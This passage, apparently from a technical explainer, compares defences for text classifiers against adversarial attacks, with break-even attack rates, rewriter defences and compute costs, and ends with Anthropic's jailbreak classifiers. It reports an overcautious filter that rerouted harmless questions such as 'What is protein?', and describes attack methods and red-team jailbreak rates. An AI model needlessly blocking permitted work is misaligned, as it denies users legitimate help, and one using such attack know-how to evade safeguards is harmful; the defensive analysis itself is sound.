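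*Antares-Smaug* also reports uneven transfer. Fine-tuning on known attacks cut the success rate of unseen sentence insertions to 3%, from 33% for a control trained on unaltered copies. The success rate of character edits fell only from 25% to 20%, even though the known attacks included some character noise. The unseen sentences were mostly new wordings of a known attack, which may be why the model resisted them so well.

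*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* has the widest comparison. Its models include rerankers, which reorder search results, and reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers. Some attacks edited a bad text until it outscored a good one. Others inserted an unrelated sentence into a good text and succeeded if the text's score rose. In the table, "Edits" are changes to characters and words made by simple rules. The fourth column shows an attack in which a language model proposed plausible replacement words. None of the training methods used this attack.

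| Model | Training | Edits | Plausible replacements | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | Ordinary | 94.2% | 93.8% | 21.1% |
| | Against edits | 75.6% | 90.7% | 23.0% |
| | Against insertions | 96.2% | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| | Combined | 80.8% | 92.4% | 0.3% |
| Reward model | Ordinary | 93.3% | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| | Against edits | 67.0% | 96.0% | 1.8% |
| | Against insertions | 85.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
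| | Combined | 62.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

*Attack success rates, so lower is better. Combined training also includes embedding-space shifts and gradient-guided word swaps.*

For the reranker, training against either edits or inserted sentences gave no protection against the other. For the reward model, however, training against insertions also lowered the success of edits by eight points. Whether robustness to one attack carries over to another therefore depends on the model as well as the attack.

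Combined training gave the broadest protection, but mostly because it included more of the attacks used in the test. The plausible-replacement attack, which it left out, still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Each attack had up to 512 steps, and a smaller budget would have lowered the success rates against every model. Combined training did slow the unseen attack, raising the average number of steps from 88 to 116 for the reranker and from 49 to 83 for the reward model.

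None of the four attacks on TaiChi inserts whole sentences, so its results don't show how well it resists an attacker who pads a hostile review with friendly but irrelevant text. A developer could add padded reviews to TaiChi's training pairs, and its losses would apply to them as they do to any other attacked text. Judging by the scoring models, this would probably protect well against padding but much less against kinds of attack still missing from the training pairs.

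## Which model should be put into service?

A more robust classifier makes fewer mistakes on attacked texts and usually a few more on ordinary ones, so the right choice depends on how common attacks are. Let $\pi$ be the attack rate, the share of inputs in deployment that an adversary has altered. A model with clean accuracy $C$ and robust accuracy $R$ has an expected accuracy of

$$A(\pi) = (1-\pi)\,C + \pi R$$

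This is a straight line from $C$, when nobody attacks, down to $R$, when every input is an attack. Suppose model 1 has the higher clean accuracy and model 2 the higher robust accuracy. Their lines cross where the loss on ordinary text equals the gain on attacked text:

$$(1-\pi)(C_1-C_2) = \pi(R_2-R_1) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^* = \frac{C_1-C_2}{(C_1-C_2)+(R_2-R_1)}$$

Below the break-even rate $\pi^*$, model 1 makes fewer mistakes overall. Above it, model 2 does.

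### Break-even rates from published figures

On SST-2 under TextFooler, TaiChi lost 0.9 points of clean accuracy and gained 13.2 points of robust accuracy compared with the clean-only model. TaiChi therefore makes fewer mistakes overall when more than about 6.4% of inputs are attacks (0.9/14.1). If 200 of 10,000 reviews are attacks, the clean-only model makes about 911 mistakes and TaiChi about 973. If 1,000 are attacks, the clean-only model makes about 1,595 and TaiChi about 1,544.

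| Compared with an undefended model | Clean accuracy lost | Robust accuracy gained | Break-even attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaiChi, SST-2, TextFooler | 0.9 | 13.2 | 6.4% |
| TaiChi, SST-2, PWWS | 0.9 | 18.8 | 4.6% |
| TaiChi, AG News, TextFooler | 0.6 | 35.3 | 1.7% |
| PGD, SST-2, TextFooler | 3.2 | 4.8 | 40% |
| TRADES, SST-2, TextFooler | 5.1 | 1.3 | 80% |
| Fixed adapter average, five tasks | 1.1 | 17.0 | 6.1% |
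| AdpMixup, five tasks | 0.1 | 21.7 | 0.5% |

*Losses and gains in points. The PGD and TRADES figures come from Zhu, Liu and colleagues, and the last two rows from Nguyen and Le's tests with RoBERTa.*

PGD and TRADES would be poor choices for SST-2 unless attacks were extremely common. AdpMixup has the lowest break-even rate, but its robust accuracy was measured on texts attacked in advance. A fresh attack would probably reduce the gain.

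The break-even rate of 6.4% is a rough estimate, because the loss of 0.9 points is only about 16 sentences in a test set of 1,821. If TaiChi and the clean-only model gave different answers on 6% of the sentences, the 95% margin on that loss would be about plus or minus 1.1 points. The break-even rate could then be anywhere from zero to 13%.

With more than two candidates, the best model can change several times as attacks become more common. In the CIFAR-100 image results for mixed outputs, the standard model has the highest expected accuracy up to an attack rate of 14%, adaptive smoothing from 14% to 40%, and MixedNUTS from 40% to 90%. The robust model on its own is best only if at least 90% of inputs are attacks.

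### Errors that cost different amounts

Expected accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a mistake on an attacked text costs $k$ times as much as one on an ordinary text, the robustness gain counts $k$ times:

$$\pi^* = \frac{C_1-C_2}{(C_1-C_2)+k\,(R_2-R_1)}$$

If a mistake on an attacked input counts ten times as much as one on an ordinary input ($k = 10$), TaiChi's break-even rate on SST-2 falls from 6.4% to 0.9/132.9, or about 0.7%. If a mistake on an ordinary input counts ten times as much instead, the rate rises to 41%.

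The harm from errors also differs by class. The spam classifier in *Evasion Attacks* labelled 98.75% of 558 text messages correctly. It missed 5 of 71 spam messages (7.0%) and blocked 2 of 487 legitimate ones (0.4%). Only spammers have a reason to disguise their messages. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about malware, where a defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless.

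For a filter of this kind, it is better to keep the classes apart. Let $s$ be the share of messages that are spam, $a$ the share of spam that is disguised, $f$ the share of legitimate messages that the filter blocks, and $m$ and $m'$ the shares of plain and disguised spam that it misses. If a blocked message costs $c_f$ and a missed one $c_m$, the expected cost per message is

$$c_f\,(1-s)\,f + c_m\,s\,\big[(1-a)\,m + a\,m'\big]$$

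Suppose 12.7% of messages are spam, as in that test set, and a robust filter lowers $m'$ from 90% to 70% but raises $f$ from 0.4% to 0.8%. If both errors are equally bad, the robust filter is better once spammers disguise 14% of their messages. If blocking a legitimate message is ten times as bad as letting spam through, the robust filter is worse even when every spam message is disguised. A single robust accuracy averaged over both classes would not separate the two kinds of error.

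### Estimating the attack rate

Developers rarely know $\pi$, but they can sometimes put an upper limit on it. If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen inputs and find no attacks, the attack rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. At that rate, TaiChi would be the better choice for SST-2 only if an error under attack did at least 23 times as much harm as an ordinary one. This limit holds only if reviewers can recognise an attack, which is much easier when the attack scrambles letters than when it substitutes a well-chosen synonym.

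The count should include only the texts that attackers finally submit. TextFooler makes about 169 trial queries per SST-2 sentence, so if one input in 1,000 is a finished attack and the attacker searches on the live system, these queries make up about 14% of all traffic. Counting them as attacks would greatly overstate $\pi$. They also give the operator a chance to stop the search, for example by limiting how many similar texts one account can submit.

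A larger problem is that $\pi$ and $R$ both depend on the model in service. Some attackers may give up when their success rate falls, which lowers $\pi$, but others will adapt. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, so robust accuracy measured with a standard attack is probably too optimistic.

Attackers may also try again. Suppose an attacker whose review fails to fool the classifier can write and attack a second one, with the same chance of success. TaiChi would classify both correctly 4.1% of the time and the clean-only model 0.5% of the time. TaiChi's advantage shrinks from 13.2 points to 3.6, and the break-even rate rises to 20%.

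### Rewriting the input

Another option is to keep the accurate classifier unchanged and repair each text before classifying it. In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) trained a rewriter called ATINTER to do this. It is based on T5, a language model that generates one text from another.

To make training examples, they ran TextFooler against a BERT classifier on the whole training set and kept every intermediate version of each text as well as the final one. The rewriter learned to turn each version back into the original text. They also trained it to copy unaltered texts so that it would leave ordinary inputs alone.

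| SST-2, BERT | Undefended | With ATINTER | Break-even attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 92.4% | 92.0% | |
| TextFooler | 4.8% | 24.0% | 2% |
| PWWS | 13.4% | 22.9% | 4% |
| TextBugger | 31.3% | 40.5% | 4% |
| DeepWordBug | 18.6% | 25.3% | 6% |
| BAE | 33.9% | 34.2% | over 50% |

With the ATINTER rewriter, clean accuracy fell by only three or four sentences out of 872. ATINTER gave some protection against three attacks it had not trained on, including DeepWordBug, which introduces typos, but almost none against BAE, which uses a language model to choose replacement words. Whether to serve ATINTER therefore depends heavily on which attack people use.

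Gupta and colleagues define accuracy under attack as 100% minus the attack success rate. If their success rate excludes texts the classifier already got wrong, as is common, robust accuracy under TextFooler rose from 4.4% to 22.1%. The break-even rate would still be about 2%.

The same rewriter also helped classifiers it had not trained against. Without retraining, it raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 5.0% to 25.1%, and two smaller models gained about 15 points each. Although trained on film reviews, it also repaired some news items, for example changing "bushmeat barter" back to "bushmeat trade". On AG News, it raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 18.2% to 30.8%, though a rewriter trained on news reached 73.0%. On MNLI's sentence pairs, it added less than two points. One rewriter could protect several similar classifiers, but a very different task would probably need its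 own.

The larger rewriter defended BERT much better than the smaller one. Averaged over the five attacks, BERT scored 20.4% undefended, 21.9% with a 60-million-parameter rewriter, and 45.9% with a 3-billion-parameter rewriter. The larger rewriter has about 27 times as many parameters as the BERT classifier.

*DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) retested ATINTER and found a similar benefit on news, where it raised accuracy under TextFooler attack from 10.2% to 68.0%. On IMDB, accuracy rose only from 7.7% to 25.0%. IMDB reviews are several times longer than the news texts, which gives an attacker more words to change and the rewriter more chances to miss a change.

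An attacker could also target the rewriter. Gupta and colleagues think this would be difficult because the attacker sees only the classifier's scores, but they did not test it.

### Training and serving costs

The options differ in what they cost to train, run and update.

| Option | Extra training | Models run per text | Delay | Adjustable after release | Work for a new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
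| Clean-only model | None | 1 | Lowest | No | No defence to update |
| Fused clean model | Attacked texts, two full models | 1 | Lowest | No | Retrain both models |
| Fixed adapter average | Attacked texts, small adapters | 1 | Lowest | Mixing weight | Train one adapter |
| AdpMixup | Attacked texts, small adapters | 3 | About double | Mixing rule | Train one adapter |
| Mixed outputs | One robust model | 2 | Lowest, if run in parallel | Mixing weight | Retrain the robust model |
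| Clean model with rewriter | Attacked texts, one rewriter | 2 | About four times | Can be switched off | Retrain the rewriter |

*AdpMixup's figures are for one known attack. Any of these classifiers also allows a change in how confident it must be before it flags a text.*

A fused clean model takes no more compute to run than a clean-only one, because the second model is needed only in training. The extra training compute is also modest for a dataset the size of Chen and colleagues' SST-2. Attacking about 6,900 training sentences with 169 queries each takes about 1.2 million classifications. Training both models on both versions of each sentence for three epochs takes about 83,000, plus the weight updates, so producing the attacked texts probably takes most of the extra compute.

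The rewriter is slow because it generates text piece by piece. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, it took 95 milliseconds per input, compared with 22 for a retrained classifier called SHIELD. Longer texts should take more time.

Measurements by Li and colleagues show that other defences shift computation between training and service. FreeLB++ is a version of FreeLB. DiffuseDef adds a small network that puts random noise into a text's internal vectors, removes the noise, and averages ten such copies.

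| AG News, BERT | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (TextFooler) | Training time | Billion operations per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.4% | 10.2% | 1× | 46 |
| InfoBERT | 95.0% | 35.5% | 6.5× | 46 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.0% | 54.7% | 10.5× | 46 |
| DiffuseDef added to FreeLB++ | 94.8% | 84.5% | 1.1× more | 267 |

All three defended models beat the undefended one on both measures, so the break-even rate here is zero and their only disadvantage is the extra computation. FreeLB++ needs much more computation, but only during training, while DiffuseDef needs nearly six times as much for every text it classifies. DiffuseDef still needs less than two older methods that run the whole classifier on ten altered copies of each text, which took 459 billion operations.

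DiffuseDef's 84.5% may overstate its robustness. The random noise changes the model's probabilities from one query to the next, which makes it harder for TextFooler to find the important words. DiffuseDef's accuracy on AG News was 59.4% against an attack that uses the model's gradients.

An adjustable mixture is useful when the attack rate is unknown or changes. Nguyen and Le tried fixed adapter mixtures in steps of 0.1 at different attack rates. An even mixture was often far from the best, while AdpMixup came much closer without being given the attack rate. Covering a new attack takes only one more small adapter, but all the adversarial adapters must then run on each text to set the mixture.

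To save computation, AdpMixup can use all its adapters only on texts that its detector flags. In Nguyen and Le's detection test, it used them all on at most about 30% of the 1,000 texts, but this lowered accuracy from 88.3% to 85.6%. If the detector flagged 300 texts, including three quarters of the 150 attacked ones, it also flagged about 188 of the 850 ordinary ones, or 22%. That rate is acceptable if a flag only triggers a second check, but far too high if it blocks the message.

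### A classifier in production

Anthropic uses a similar two-stage design to screen conversations with its chatbot Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These classifiers are a rare case with published figures for both false alarms on real traffic and resistance to attack, though Anthropic didn't build them with a method like TaiChi.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the first generation of these classifiers. The prototype refused too many harmless requests, but an updated version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get past a chatbot's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4% and increased computation by 23.7%.

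Suppose one query in a million is a jailbreak attempt. Such a filter then wrongly refuses about 3,800 harmless queries for every 0.8 successful jailbreaks it prevents, so it is worthwhile if a successful jailbreak does at least 4,700 times as much harm as a needless refusal. That ratio is easy to accept for help with a weapon that could kill many people, but absurd for a rude film review.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) greatly reduces the compute the system needs. The first stage is a probe, a linear classifier applied to activations Claude produces anyway, so it adds almost no compute. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model also scores the conversation, and the final score is a weighted average of their logits, 55% from the probe and 45% from the language model. In tests on saved jailbreaks, the errors of the probe and the language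 model were more independent of each other than those of two separate language models, which probably explains why combining them helped.

| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
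| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

*Computing cost is relative to the first-generation design.*

The last row comes from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the system scored real traffic. Per million queries, it would have sent about 55,000 (5.5%) to the second stage and refused 500. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the false-alarm rate is at most 0.05%.

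Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported for the original system. The drop is only about a third when measured from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues list for the first-generation design. The final system also refused more queries than the two-stage version without a probe, so its lower vulnerability rate may have come with slightly more false alarms.

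The evidence for that lower vulnerability rate is thin. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts over roughly 1,700 hours. At the first-generation rate, they would have expected 3.7, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The saving in computation is much more certain.

Anthropic has also had to adjust its filters after release. It set them very strictly for Claude Fable 5, which has the same hacking abilities as a model the company had chosen not to release to the public. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" was enough to move a user to a less capable model. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms but still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens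 Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). A false alarm also does less harm if the question goes to a weaker model than if it is refused outright, so a developer who reroutes flagged questions can use a stricter filter.
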